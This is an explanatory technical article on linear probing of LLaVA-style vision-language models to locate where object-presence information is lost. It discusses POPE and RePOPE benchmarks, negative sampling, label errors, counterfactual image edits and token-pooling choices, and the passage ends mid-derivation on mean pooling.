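# Probing for object presence at each stage of a vision-language model: encoder, projector and language-model layers

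## The three stages of a vision-language model and the idea of a probe

A vision-language model takes an image and text and produces text. The models discussed here have three stages. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a projector converts those vectors into a form the language model accepts, and the language model processes them together with the user's question to generate a reply. Sometimes the reply names an object that is not in the image. Researchers call this error object hallucination, and they have tried to trace it to particular stages of the model. One method is probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier on the model's activations (the numbers it computes between image and answer) and checks at which stage the classifier can no longer tell whether the object is in the image.

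### Object hallucination and the yes-or-no question

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the error with a model's caption that lists a meat bowl, a bottle, a beverage and a condiment, none of which are in the photograph. Captions are a poor basis for measuring the error, though, because the rate depends on how the prompt is worded. LLaVA, an early open model, mentioned at least one absent object in 32.7% of its captions when asked for "a short caption" and in 62.7% when asked for "a brief description".

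Their alternative is a benchmark, POPE, that asks about one object at a time, with questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" Half of the questions concern objects that are present and half concern objects that are absent, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%. The format also suits work on a model's internals. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) favours existence questions because their answers are binary and don't depend on the attributes of objects or the relations between them. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the answer is also a single token (a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which language models process text). Researchers therefore know which position in the text to examine.

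Models do reasonably well on POPE but still make many mistakes. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5 and reported F1 scores for its 7-billion-parameter version. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that the model finds. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 87.3 when the absent objects in the questions were chosen at random and 84.2 when they were objects that usually appear with the ones in the picture. The original LLaVA scored 76.3 and 70.1. Liu and colleagues note that the original LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions, which they attribute to the lack of such questions in its training data. This yes-bias can lower a model's score even if it represents the image well.

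### One image through LLaVA-1.5-7B

Probing experiments usually use LLaVA-1.5-7B, and its pipeline is simple enough to follow by hand. An example input is a photograph and the question about the dog.

The model's configuration file, Hugging Face's *llava-1.5-7b-hf / config.json*, sets the input at 336 by 336 pixels and the patch size at 14, so the encoder cuts the photograph into 24 × 24 = 576 square patches. The encoder is a CLIP model, trained to match images with their captions. It has 24 layers, and LLaVA takes the output of the second-to-last one, which consists of 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. By this depth, attention has mixed information between patches, so the vector for a patch of sky may contain something about a dog in the opposite corner.

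The projector is a two-layer MLP, meaning two matrix multiplications with a simple non-linear function between them. It handles each patch vector separately and turns its 1,024 numbers into 4,096, the width of the language model. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives its size as 21 million parameters, which matches the 1,024 × 4,096 weights in the first layer plus the 4,096 × 4,096 in the second, about 20.97 million in total. The output has four times as many numbers as the input, but it can't hold more information about the photograph, because the input is the projector's only source of that information.

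The 576 projected vectors enter the language model as image tokens, next to the text tokens of the question. The language model is Vicuna-7B, which has 32 layers (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). Every layer outputs one vector of 4,096 numbers per token. Each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, and in LLaVA's prompt the image comes before the question. The activations at the image tokens are therefore the same whether the user asks about a dog or a toaster, and any processing specific to the question has to happen at the text tokens.

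After layer 32, the LM head, the last linear layer, takes the vector at the final token and produces a score for each entry in the vocabulary. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) writes this step as a matrix that maps the last layer's hidden state to the next-token distribution. For the dog question, only the scores for "Yes" and "No" matter much.

| Stage | Component | Size of what comes out |
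|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | CLIP, layer 23 of 24 | 576 × 1,024 |
| Projector output | two-layer MLP | 576 × 4,096 |
| Each language-model layer | Vicuna-7B, layers 1 to 32 | (576 + number of other tokens) × 4,096 |
| Answer | LM head, at the final token | 32,064 scores |

Some models use a Q-Former as the projector. In this module, a small fixed set of learned query vectors gathers information from the image by cross-attention. The Q-Former in *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes in 257 encoder vectors and outputs 32.

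### The linear probe

The method goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who wanted to know what each layer of an image classifier contributed. They fitted a separate linear classifier to the features of every layer and compared the error rates. For object presence, the version that Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, use has two steps. The first averages the vectors $h_1, \dots, h_N$ of the $N$ tokens at a stage into one vector (mean pooling):

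$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i$$

The second multiplies the average by a weight matrix, adds an offset and converts the two resulting scores into probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W\bar{h} + b)$$

The softmax function ensures that the two numbers in $p$ are positive and sum to one. They are the probe's estimated probabilities for "dog present" and "dog absent".

Training changes only $W$ and $b$, and the vision-language model stays frozen. The researcher runs a few thousand labelled photographs through the model, stores the activations, and adjusts $W$ and $b$ until the probe predicts the labels as well as it can. This problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. If training also updated the model's weights, the probe's accuracy would measure what the model could learn about dogs rather than what its activations already contain.

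Pooling keeps the probe small. At the encoder the probe has 2 × 1,024 weights and two offsets, or 2,050 numbers, and inside the language model it has 8,194. A probe that read all 576 projected vectors side by side would need about 4.7 million weights, and with several thousand training images it could memorise them. Alain and Bengio raise this concern and suggest pooling over image positions as one remedy.

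A probe needs a model's activations, which limits the models that people outside the developing company can study. Hugging Face's *llava 1.5 7b hf* gives instructions for running LLaVA-1.5-7B on one's own hardware, where every activation can be inspected. A company that offers its model only through an interface returns text and sometimes token probabilities, so outsiders can measure the answer but not the activations that led to it. The published curves therefore come from open-weight models. For example, Li, Tang and colleagues studied LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL, and Li, Zhou and colleagues probed LLaVA-1.5-7B. We can only guess whether the same curves would hold for the large closed models.

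### Unrecoverable to whom

The natural question is at which stage object presence becomes unrecoverable. It has no single answer until someone specifies who is doing the recovering.

Suppose a probe can be any classifier, however complicated. The data-processing inequality then limits what it can find at each stage. If $Y$ is a function of $X$, and $Z$ is a function of $Y$, then $Z$ can't contain more information about $X$ than $Y$ does. Alain and Bengio apply this to a network that has to decide whether a photograph shows a lion. The answer is at most one bit, and no layer can have more information about it than the previous layer. If the projector output contained no information about an object's presence, the language model could not recover it. The inequality covers all the activations at a stage taken together. A probe that reads only some of the tokens may find more at a later layer,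 because that layer can move information from tokens the probe ignores to tokens it reads.

A linear classifier is much weaker, and for it the curve can go up as well as down. Suppose a stage held just two numbers per image, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a dog was present exactly when the two matched. A small two-layer network could classify every case correctly, but a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right. In real networks the effect is large. Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, and found that the error fell from 99% on raw pixels to 31% at the last block, even though the pixels contain all the information that the last block does. The network had rearranged that information into a form that a linear classifier could use. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Jing, Chen and colleagues,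 2025) uses a measure called usable information, which is how much a chosen family of classifiers can learn about a label from a representation.

The model's own later layers also read the output of earlier ones, and unlike a probe, they affect the answer. They can do better than a linear probe because they are non-linear, or worse because their weights come from general training rather than from a few thousand labelled dog pictures. The LM head, for example, answers a yes-or-no question by comparing two weighted sums of the same final vector, so it acts as a linear probe whose weights were not fitted to that question.

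Papers often draw conclusions about one of these readers from results with another. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the usual reasoning for the positions of data points in a chart. If probes fail in both the encoder and the language model, the encoder never represented the information; if they succeed in the encoder and fail in the language model, the connection between the two is the bottleneck. This reasoning is sound for the unrestricted classifier, but with linear probes, a drop in accuracy might mean only that the language model has recoded the positions in a form that a linear probe can't read. The experiment found perfect linear accuracy in the encoder and lower accuracy in the language model, and the paper's explanation includes both further non-linear processing and an inefficient hand-off.

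This also partly resolves a current dispute over what causes hallucination. *NoLan* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5's encoder does detect object presence in images on which the full model hallucinates. *Beyond Language Priors* (2026) attributes hallucination to the visual features, because LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE accuracy was 0.822 with a weaker encoder and 0.864 with a stronger one. Both can be right if CLIP's vectors hold enough information for a classifier to find the object, but a better encoder presents it in a form that the language model uses more reliably. The disagreement between Jing and colleagues, who fault the encoder and the projector's alignment of image with text, and Li, Zhou and colleagues, who fault the LM head, is harder to resolve.

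### A four-point curve

An invented example shows how easy it is to over-read a probe accuracy curve. A researcher tests on 200 photographs, half of them with a dog, and gets these results:

| Stage | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Probe on encoder output | 96 |
| Probe on projector output | 95 |
| Probe on last language-model layer | 90 |
| The model's own answer | 75 |

These results appear to show that the encoder detects the dog, the projector preserves that information, the language model loses a little of it, and the LM head discards the rest. Fifteen of the 21 lost points fall in the last step. Li, Zhou and colleagues drew this conclusion from a real curve with a similar shape.

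Some of the changes in score are too small to interpret. The fall from 96% to 95% amounts to two photographs out of 200, and the standard error at that score is about 1.5 points. The score of 96% might also have little to do with dogs. If most of the dog pictures show parks and most of the others show kitchens, a probe that detects grass will do very well.

The big drop at the end, from 90 to 75, compares a trained probe with the model's own answers. The probe was trained on dog pictures, which also set its threshold between "present" and "absent", and the model's answer had neither advantage. A model that answers "yes" to all 100 dog pictures and to 50 of the others scores exactly 75, so yes-bias alone could account for the number. The probe and the model's answer may also depend on different tokens. If the 90 comes from a probe on the image tokens, the LM head had no direct access to what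 that probe used, since it reads only the final token. The fault could then lie in the attention layers, which should have carried the information to that token.

Average accuracy also doesn't show how well a probe does on the images the model gets wrong. The model got 50 of the 200 photographs wrong, and the last-layer probe got 20 wrong. If all 20 of the probe's errors are among the model's 50, the probe was right on 30 of them, or 60%. If none are, it was right on all 50. The curve is the same either way, but in the first case many of the model's failures do not come from the LM head. This is a reason to test probes on the hallucinated images alone, as *NoLan* does for the encoder.

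Even a perfect probe shows only that the activations contain a signal for the dog. The model might not use that signal when it answers. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

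## Choosing the images and labels the probe is trained and tested on

The dog probe in the invented example scored 96% at the encoder, but it could have done so by detecting grass. Whether it did depends on four decisions a researcher makes before reading any activations: whether to train a separate probe for each object class, where to get the labels, how to pick the images without the object, and which images to test on. Some of these decisions can change a probe's score by tens of percentage points.

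### One probe per class, or one for all classes

The simpler design trains a separate probe for each class, so the probe doesn't need the class as an input. Li, Zhou and colleagues built their probes this way, using 7,000 photographs from COCO, a public collection in which human annotators marked objects from 80 classes.

The other design trains one probe on all classes, with the class name as a second input, so the probe has far more training data. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) assembled data of this kind to fine-tune a model. It took COCO images with at least three objects and wrote two "yes" and two "no" questions for each, about 160,000 questions in all.

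A linear probe can't make proper use of the name, though. Let $h$ be the image vector and $c$ a vector for the class name. A linear probe that reads both computes

$$s = w \cdot h + v \cdot c + b$$

and answers "present" when $s$ is positive. Take one photograph with a dog and no cat ($h_1$) and another with a cat and no dog ($h_2$). The scores for $h_1$ with "dog" and $h_2$ with "cat" should both be positive, so their sum should be positive. The scores for $h_1$ with "cat" and $h_2$ with "dog" should both be negative, so their sum should be negative. But both sums equal $w \cdot (h_1 + h_2) + v \cdot (c_{\text{dog}} + c_{\text{cat}}) + 2b$, so no choice of weights works. The probe would need a term that multiplies the two vectors, such as $h^\top M c$. With 1,024 numbers in each vector, $M$ alone has about a million weights.

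The difficulty disappears at the text tokens, where the language model has already combined the name with the image, so a linear probe can detect a general signal that the named object is present. A single linear probe would therefore score close to chance at the encoder but well in the language model, and the curve would seem to show the language model finding objects that the encoder had missed. Training a separate probe for each object keeps the task the same at every stage.

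Single-class probes need many labeled images of each class. POPE has 1,500 "yes" questions spread over 80 classes, fewer than 19 per class on average, so it can test probes but is much too small to train them. Results for one class may also not carry over to another. Dogs tend to take up more of the image than forks, for example, so a claim about object presence in general needs several classes of different sizes.

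### Whether the object is there, or whether the model will be wrong

Probes can also be trained on labels that describe the model's answer rather than the photograph. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) trained small non-linear probes to predict whether a vision-language model's answer would contain a hallucination, using activations computed before the model writes anything. They ran eight models on 10,000 image-question pairs from six benchmarks, and GPT-4 labelled each answer by comparing it with a reference.

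On a question such as "Is there a fork in the image?", the two labels come apart like this:

| Photograph | Model's answer | Presence label | Error label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Fork | No | 1 | 1 |
| No fork | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| No fork | No | 0 | 0 |

The error label is 1 exactly when the photograph and the answer disagree. An encoder could represent forks perfectly without helping to predict errors, because an error also depends on the language model's answer. Conversely, if a model tends to fail on dark or crowded photographs, a probe can predict its errors by detecting darkness or crowding, without any information about forks.

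In HALP, Kogilathota and colleagues report AUROC, the chance that a probe assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing. Averaged over the eight models, it was 0.69 at the encoder, 0.69 at the last image token in the final layer, and 0.87 at the last token of the question. These scores measure how well probes predict wrong answers, not object presence, so they don't show that the encoder barely registers objects. The models erred on 46.9% of questions about time and video but on only 7.1% of those about attributes. A probe at the last token of the question can learn which types are risky, whereas the encoder has no access to the question.

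The labels are also somewhat noisy. GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of three annotators on 97% of 200 sampled answers. That is good agreement, but the models erred on only about 8% of object-related questions, so a few wrong labels in every hundred could make up a noticeable share of the recorded errors. This is tolerable for HALP, which aims to flag risky questions before the model answers. But a researcher who wants to find where information about an object disappears needs the presence label.

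### How to draw the absent cases

POPE offers three ways to choose absent objects. It asks six questions about each of 500 COCO validation images. The "yes" questions are the same in all three versions, and the "no" questions differ:

- Random sampling picks any three classes that annotators did not mark in the image.
- Popular sampling picks the three most frequent classes in the whole dataset that the image lacks.
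- Adversarial sampling ranks classes by how often they appear together with the objects in the image and picks the top three that the image lacks.

Models are progressively less accurate on these sets. InstructBLIP, which has a Q-Former projector, was 88.7% accurate with random negatives, 81.4% with popular ones and 74.4% with adversarial ones. It found about the same share of the present objects each time, so nearly all of the drop comes from questions about absent objects. It answered about 84%, 69% and 55% of those questions correctly, calculated from the published accuracy and recall. Li, Du and colleagues designed the harder sets around the mistakes they saw in captions. In four models, between 42% and 55% of the hallucinated objects in an image belonged to COCO's ten most frequent classes. In photographs with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the hallucinated objects belonged to the ten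 classes that most often appear with dining tables.

Random negatives are easy because a class drawn at random usually doesn't fit the scene. If the question "Is there a snowboard in the image?" is paired with a kitchen photograph, a classifier that recognises kitchens can answer it without detecting snowboards.

Per-class probes have the same problem, except that the researcher samples images for a fixed object, whereas POPE samples objects for a fixed image. If the negatives for a fork probe are sampled at random, most will show scenes such as streets, beaches and sports. Suppose that 80% of the photographs with a fork are dining scenes, but only 10% of the negatives are. A classifier that detects dining scenes but not forks, and answers "present" for every dining scene, would be right on 80% of the positives and 90% of the negatives, or 85% overall if there are equal numbers of each.

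In general, if a share $a$ of the positives and a share $b$ of the negatives are dining scenes, the accuracy of this classifier is

$$\frac{a + (1 - b)}{2}$$

If the researcher instead draws negatives so that 80% of them are also dining scenes, the classifier is still right on 80% of the positives but on only 20% of the negatives, so it scores 50% overall.

The choice of negatives can change the conclusion about a stage. Suppose the encoder represents forks well enough for a probe to score 95% with either set, and the projector then removes all information about forks but keeps information about the scene. The score falls to 85% with random negatives, which looks like a modest loss, but to 50% with matched negatives.

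The training set needs matching too. A probe trained on random negatives may learn to detect dining scenes, since that alone gives 85% accuracy, and then fail on matched test images even though the activations do contain information about the fork. Dining scenes should make up the same share of the positives and the negatives, because having too many among the negatives also creates a shortcut. If 95% of the negatives were dining scenes, a classifier could score 57.5% by predicting "absent" for dining scenes and "present" for all others. POPE's adversarial method always chooses the most frequently co-occurring objects, so copying it directly could overshoot in this way.

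Popular sampling has another weakness when the probe receives the class name. Its "no" questions are all about very common classes, so the answer to a question about a toaster is almost certainly "yes", and a classifier that reads only the question can score above 50%. Asking about each class equally often in images that contain it and images that don't removes this clue.

### How much a probe can learn from the background

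The fork numbers are invented, but Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, measured something close to the effect they illustrate. They took COCO photographs and used masks from *ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) to separate the main object from its background. They then made several versions of each photograph, some with a plain background and some with the object reduced to a silhouette. They trained linear probes on mean-pooled activations at each stage to pick the central object's class from a list, so a guess would be right much less than half the time.

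The table gives accuracy in percent for the encoder of LLaVA-NeXT, the successor to LLaVA-1.5, and for the later stages of InstructBLIP.

| Version of the photograph | LLaVA-NeXT, encoder probe | InstructBLIP, projector probe | InstructBLIP, probe on language-model output | InstructBLIP, own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5 | 78.5 | 62.7 | 60.0 |
| Object on black | 88.3 | 90.7 | 71.4 | 61.0 |
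| Object on white | 88.2 | 89.2 | 70.6 | 56.1 |
| Silhouette on its own background | 63.7 | 69.4 | 39.8 | 41.7 |
| Silhouette on white | 47.9 | 46.9 | 24.5 | 19.4 |

When the object was reduced to a silhouette against its original background, the LLaVA-NeXT encoder probe still named it correctly in 63.7% of photographs. The outline alone gave 47.9%, so the background added about 16 points. This shows that a linear probe can use context in the encoder's output.

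The experiment does not show that a probe relies on context when the object is plainly visible. Plain backgrounds raised the encoder score by about 11 points, which Chandhok and colleagues attribute to the removal of distracting objects. A probe for presence might gain less from plain backgrounds, because a second object isn't a competing answer to a yes-or-no question. But with random negatives, context does separate "present" from "absent", so training favors a probe that uses it.

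The choice of images also changes the comparison between stages. InstructBLIP's score drops by about 16 points between the projector probe and the probe on the language model's output when both are tested on the original photographs, and by about 30 points on silhouettes with their own background. The estimated loss in the language model is therefore almost twice as large on the silhouettes.

### Missing and wrong labels

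POPE counts an object as absent if COCO's annotators didn't mark it. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked this by having two people relabel all 500 images, with a third option besides "present" and "absent" for cases that depend on how the object is defined.

| POPE label | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Ambiguous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 76.9 | 9.3 | 13.8 |
| "No", random | 98.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
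| "No", popular | 93.0 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| "No", adversarial | 90.5 | 2.2 | 7.3 |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels involve a similar or related object, such as a scooter marked as a motorcycle or parsley marked as broccoli. The wrong "no" labels mostly involve objects that are hard to see, such as people behind glass or chairs hidden by a tennis player. The ambiguous cases include teddy bears, which are labeled as bears in some images but not others.

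The table also shows a drawback of harder negatives. A class that usually accompanies the objects in a photograph is more likely to be present but unlabelled. A researcher who matches scenes to remove the shortcut will therefore collect more mislabelled negatives, and should expect to check the negatives by hand.

Correcting the labels can change a study's conclusions. Of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein compared, InternVL2.5-26B had the best average F1 on the original labels but came tenth on the corrected RePOPE labels. Many apparent hallucinations also turn out to be correct answers. *SpecLook* (2026), which describes a fast method for answering visual questions, reports 234 apparent errors among the answers its system gave after a single look at the image. Under the RePOPE labels, 137 of these answers were correct, 41 concerned ambiguous cases, and 56 were real errors.

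Wrong labels lower every score, and systematic errors can also widen the gap between the probe and the model's own answer, because only the probe is trained on those labels. From the figures above, a classifier that saw every object perfectly and matched COCO's label on half of the ambiguous cases would score only about 91% on the random set. A trained probe could score higher by learning the annotators' habits, for example that they tend to mark a mouse and keyboard as a laptop.

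Correcting the labels and removing ambiguous cases leaves RePOPE's random set unbalanced, with about 1,160 "yes" questions and 1,615 "no" questions. A classifier that always says "absent" therefore scores 58%, and scores on the corrected set should be compared with that figure unless the researcher restores the balance.

Li, Du and colleagues also built POPE questions from the output of SEEM, an automatic segmentation tool, instead of human labels. This makes it possible to use photographs that nobody has annotated. The models kept roughly the same order, but InstructBLIP's accuracy with adversarial negatives fell from 74.4% to 62.5%. Li and Du's group attributes the lower scores to SEEM's finer segmentation. Some of the fall may instead come from SEEM's mistakes, but it isn't possible to tell how much from the scores alone. Automatic labels are probably good enough for a large training set,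 where a probe can average out some noise, but a test set is small enough to check by hand.

### Removing the object from the photograph

Even if every image shows a dining scene, the photographs with forks may also show more plates or be taken from closer up. To avoid this, researchers create a counterfactual image by editing the object out of a photograph and leaving everything else the same. The original serves as the positive example and the edited copy as the negative.

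POPEv2, a benchmark by Li, Zhou and colleagues, has 500 such pairs. In each photograph, they covered one object's bounding box with a black patch, and human annotators confirmed that the object was no longer visible. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered correctly for 95.4% of the originals but only 49.0% of the covered versions.

The patch is easy to apply and certain to hide the object, but a probe can learn to detect black rectangles if covered images appear in training and always carry the label "absent". The rectangle's shape may also reveal what it covers, since a standing person leaves a tall, narrow one. One remedy is to put a patch of the same size on the original images too, away from the object. A patch that follows the object's exact outline would be worse than a rectangle, because the silhouette results show how much an outline reveals. Even a well-placed patch makes an image unlike most of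 those the encoder trained on, so the probe's score could change because the image is unusual rather than because the object is hidden.

Inpainting looks more natural because a generative model fills the gap with invented background, leaving no rectangle to detect. Malik and colleagues used it for the opposite edit, keeping the object and replacing its surroundings. Their method finds the object with a segmentation model, then gives a diffusion model the resulting mask and a caption of the scene. Reversing this method to remove a fork would require taking the fork out of the caption, and the diffusion model might still paint one next to the knife, because forks usually lie there. The removed object's shadows and reflections can also remain. A person therefore needs to check every inpainted image, though the fill may still have regularities that a probe would detect but are too subtle for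 a person to notice.

Both methods restrict which objects the test covers. Li, Zhou and colleagues used only objects that took up between 5% and 25% of the image, because smaller masks would be trivial and larger ones would remove too much else. At LLaVA-1.5's resolution, 5% is about 29 of the 576 patches. A fork on a restaurant table might cover two or three, and we can learn little from a good POPEv2 score about objects of that size, where an encoder is more likely to fail. Malik and colleagues started with 15,000 ImageNet photographs, but the segmentation model failed on many of them, so they kept only the 5,505 with a clean boundary between object and background.

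It also matters whether the vision-language model was trained on the photographs. POPEv2 uses COCO's training images, which were part of LLaVA-1.5's training data. When Li, Zhou and colleagues built a similar set from COCO's validation images, the model's F1 score was higher. They take this as a sign that the model had learned biases from its training images. Researchers who want to describe the model's behaviour on new photographs should use images it was not trained on.

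### Why a test set needs both answers

Counterfactual images are most useful in pairs of original and edited versions, but researchers may be tempted to test only on the edited ones because those are the images on which models hallucinate. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested their dog probe only on 177 photographs in which a patch covered the dog. The correct answer for every photograph was "absent", so a probe that always outputs "absent" would score 100%, the same as a probe that detects dogs perfectly.

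Intermediate cases are more likely in practice and just as hard to spot. For example, a black patch might push a probe towards "absent", so that it gives this answer for 95% of covered dogs and 60% of uncovered ones. Its accuracy would be 95% on the covered images but only 40% on the uncovered ones, an average of 67.5% over the pairs.

One-class test sets also make yes-bias a bigger problem when the probe is compared with the model's own answer. If every image lacks the object, a model biased toward "yes" loses accuracy, while a probe biased toward "no" gains it. Testing on images with and without the object reveals both biases. The researcher can also count the pairs in which the probe classifies both images correctly, a measure on which a probe that always gives the same answer scores zero.

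### A specification

A sound dataset for a fork probe would look something like this:

- The photographs are ones that the vision-language model did not train on, and both versions of an edited photograph stay on the same side of the split between training and test.
- Half of the training images contain a fork. The other half has the same share of dining scenes, which the researcher confirms by checking that a scene classifier alone scores about 50%.
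- Two people check every test label. They drop the ambiguous cases, and the researcher then rebalances the set.
- The test set has at least 500 originals and 500 counterfactual versions, which keeps the standard error near one point at 90% accuracy. If the edits use patches, the originals carry them too, away from the fork.
- Some test forks cover less than 5% of the image, with their own score. Nobody can cover these without a check that the edit worked, so they may have to come from matched photographs.
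- The same procedure runs for several other classes, including some large ones and some that appear in many kinds of scene.

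## Choosing which activations to read and how to combine them

In LLaVA-1.5, one photograph produces 18,432 activation vectors at the image tokens in the language model alone. A probe for one stage usually takes a single vector, so the researcher has to choose which tokens to use and how to combine them. Either choice can change the probe's accuracy a lot, even though the model stays the same.

### The places to read

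The last column of this table for LLaVA-1.5-7B matters because a probe can succeed on activations that have no influence on the model's answer.

| Activations | Can depend on the question | Can influence the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, patch vectors at layer 23 | No | Yes |
| Encoder, class-token output and all of layer 24 | No | No |
| Projector output | No | Yes |
| Image tokens, language-model layers 1 to 31 | No | Yes |
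| Image tokens, layer 32 | No | No |
| Text tokens of the question, layers 1 to 31 | Yes | Yes |
| Final token, layer 32 | Yes | Yes, through the LM head |

The encoder activations to read are the patch vectors from layer 23, because they are the projector's only input. Probing earlier layers as well can show whether information was more accessible there than at layer 23. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) trained probes on all 32 layers of the vision encoder in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Accuracy on geometric properties, such as the slant and curvature of a surface, peaked around layers 17 to 19 and then declined. Object presence may behave differently, but a probe on the encoder's output alone couldn't reveal such a decline.

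Probing image tokens at layer 32 can mislead, because the LM head takes only the final token and no later layer remains to move information there. Li, Zhou and colleagues nevertheless use an image-token probe to estimate how much the LM head loses. The probe scored 94.92% at the deepest layer, against 80.79% for the model's own answers. Their text-token probes scored higher still, but they averaged over the text tokens instead of reading the last one.

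The image tokens may stop affecting the output long before layer 32. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) set the image tokens of LLaVA-NeXT to zero at one layer at a time and had a language model rate the coherence of the resulting descriptions. This ruined the descriptions at early layers but made almost no difference after layer 12. A coherent description can still name the wrong objects, so this test alone doesn't show that all the object information had moved to the text tokens. However, adding vectors to the image tokens to change what the model described also worked less well at deeper layers, which suggests that the image tokens matter less there. Linear probes on the averaged image tokens nevertheless classified the photographs well throughout the model. High probe accuracy at the image tokens of a late layer is therefore weak evidence about what the model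 will answer.

### Causal masking and the object's name

Language models like Vicuna learn to predict the next token, so their attention must not reach tokens that come later. A causal mask enforces this by setting the attention weights on later tokens to zero. The vector for token $i$ at layer $\ell$ is then a function of the vectors at or before position $i$ in the layer below:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\left(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(\ell-1)}\right)$$

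LLaVA's image tokens are the same whatever the question, because they start as projector outputs and each layer computes each token only from the prompt's short fixed opening and the image tokens up to its position. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) make the same point about LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL in *Encoded but Unused*. The tokens would depend on the question if it came before the image, or in a model such as InstructBLIP, whose Q-Former also receives the question.

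A researcher can run each photograph once and train probes for all 80 COCO classes on the same image-token activations. Because of the causal mask, the token for the top-left patch can't draw on the rest of the image inside the language model, while the last image token can draw on all of it. Kogilathota and colleagues use that last token to represent the image inside the language model. But the model isn't trained to summarise the image in that token, so a poor probe score on it is weak evidence about the other 575 image tokens.

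Text tokens after the image can combine visual information with the object's name. In "Is there a fork in the image?", the tokens before "fork" can carry visual information but not the name, while tokens from "fork" onward can carry both the name and evidence about forks from the photograph. Before layer 1 the text tokens are only word embeddings, so a probe on them should score at chance when the question is the same for every photograph. Li, Zhou and colleagues, who asked about a dog every time, found that accuracy at the text tokens rose after a single layer.

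The question can leak the label to the probe if its wording varies with the class. Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, trained probes to identify dog breeds from the last token of the prompt. They asked "Does this image show an animal?" about every photograph, because a question that named the breed would have let the probe identify it without using the image. A presence question has to name the object, so preventing this leak requires asking the same question, such as whether there is a fork, about photographs with and without the object.

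The question's wording should also stay the same between training and testing. When Yu and Lee changed "show" to "feature" in the test question, accuracy at layer 13 of LLaVA-1.5 fell by about 40%. The photographs were the same, but a researcher could mistake the drop for a loss of visual information.

### Ways of combining tokens

Mean pooling is the usual choice, partly because it saves storage. At 16 bits per number, the image tokens at the projector and all 32 language-model layers take up about 156 MB per photograph, or 1.1 TB for 7,000 photographs. The averages for all 7,000 take up less than 2 GB.

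Chandhok and colleagues average over all the language model's output tokens, which makes models harder to compare. If the average covers the whole input and the text is 40 tokens long, image tokens make up 94% of the average in LLaVA-1.5 but only 44% in a Q-Former model with 32 image tokens. Averaging image and text tokens separately avoids this.

Max pooling keeps the largest value across tokens in each coordinate of the vector. This can preserve a strong signal from a single patch, but it can also preserve strong noise.

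Attention pooling computes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the tokens themselves:

$$\tilde{h} = \sum_i a_i h_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot h_j)}$$

Training adjusts the vector $q$ along with the probe's other parameters, so that tokens with evidence of a fork get more weight. Text tokens in the language model attend to the image in a similar way. But the probe's output is no longer a linear function of the activations, training is no longer a convex problem, and the score isn't directly comparable with that of a linear probe on the mean activation.

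At the encoder, a probe can read the class token, which summarizes the image. CLIP adds this extra vector to the patch vectors and trains its final output to match the caption. LLaVA discards the class token, so the projector's output has no equivalent, and the accuracy of a class-token probe can't be plotted on the same curve as accuracy at later stages.

A per-patch probe scores each token separately, and the researcher combines the scores instead of the vectors. If the probe is linear, averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the averaged vector. Taking the maximum score gives a different result and fits the question better, since a photograph contains a fork if any part of it shows one. Training such a probe properly requires patch labels, which can come from COCO's bounding boxes.

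Some per-patch methods avoid training a large probe by applying the LM head to image tokens at intermediate layers, a technique known as the logit lens. *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (2024) used it to measure a model's confidence in objects that were and weren't in the image. Veikherman and colleagues instead compute the share of the vocabulary that ranks below the object's name at each token and combine these shares into one score per layer. They then train a small classifier on the 32 or so layer scores.

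They compared their method with one that takes the highest probability of the object's name over all tokens and layers. On LLaVA-1.6, their method reached an AUROC of 0.90 and the other 0.53, which is close to chance. The gap comes from how the methods score and combine tokens, since both apply the LM head to image tokens. The test was to tell the object's region from the rest of the same photograph, so these figures measure how well the methods locate an object that is present, not how well they detect that an object is absent.

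### How mean pooling dilutes small objects

Suppose a fork covers 6 of the 576 patches. Each patch vector's projection onto the probe direction is independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, plus a shift $\delta$ if the patch shows the fork. The signal-to-noise ratio in a single fork patch is $\delta/\sigma$.

Averaging all 576 values reduces the shift to $6\delta/576 = \delta/96$. It also reduces the noise, but only to $\sigma/\sqrt{576} = \sigma/24$. The ratio after pooling is

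$$\frac{\delta/96}{\sigma/24} = \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{\delta}{\sigma}$$

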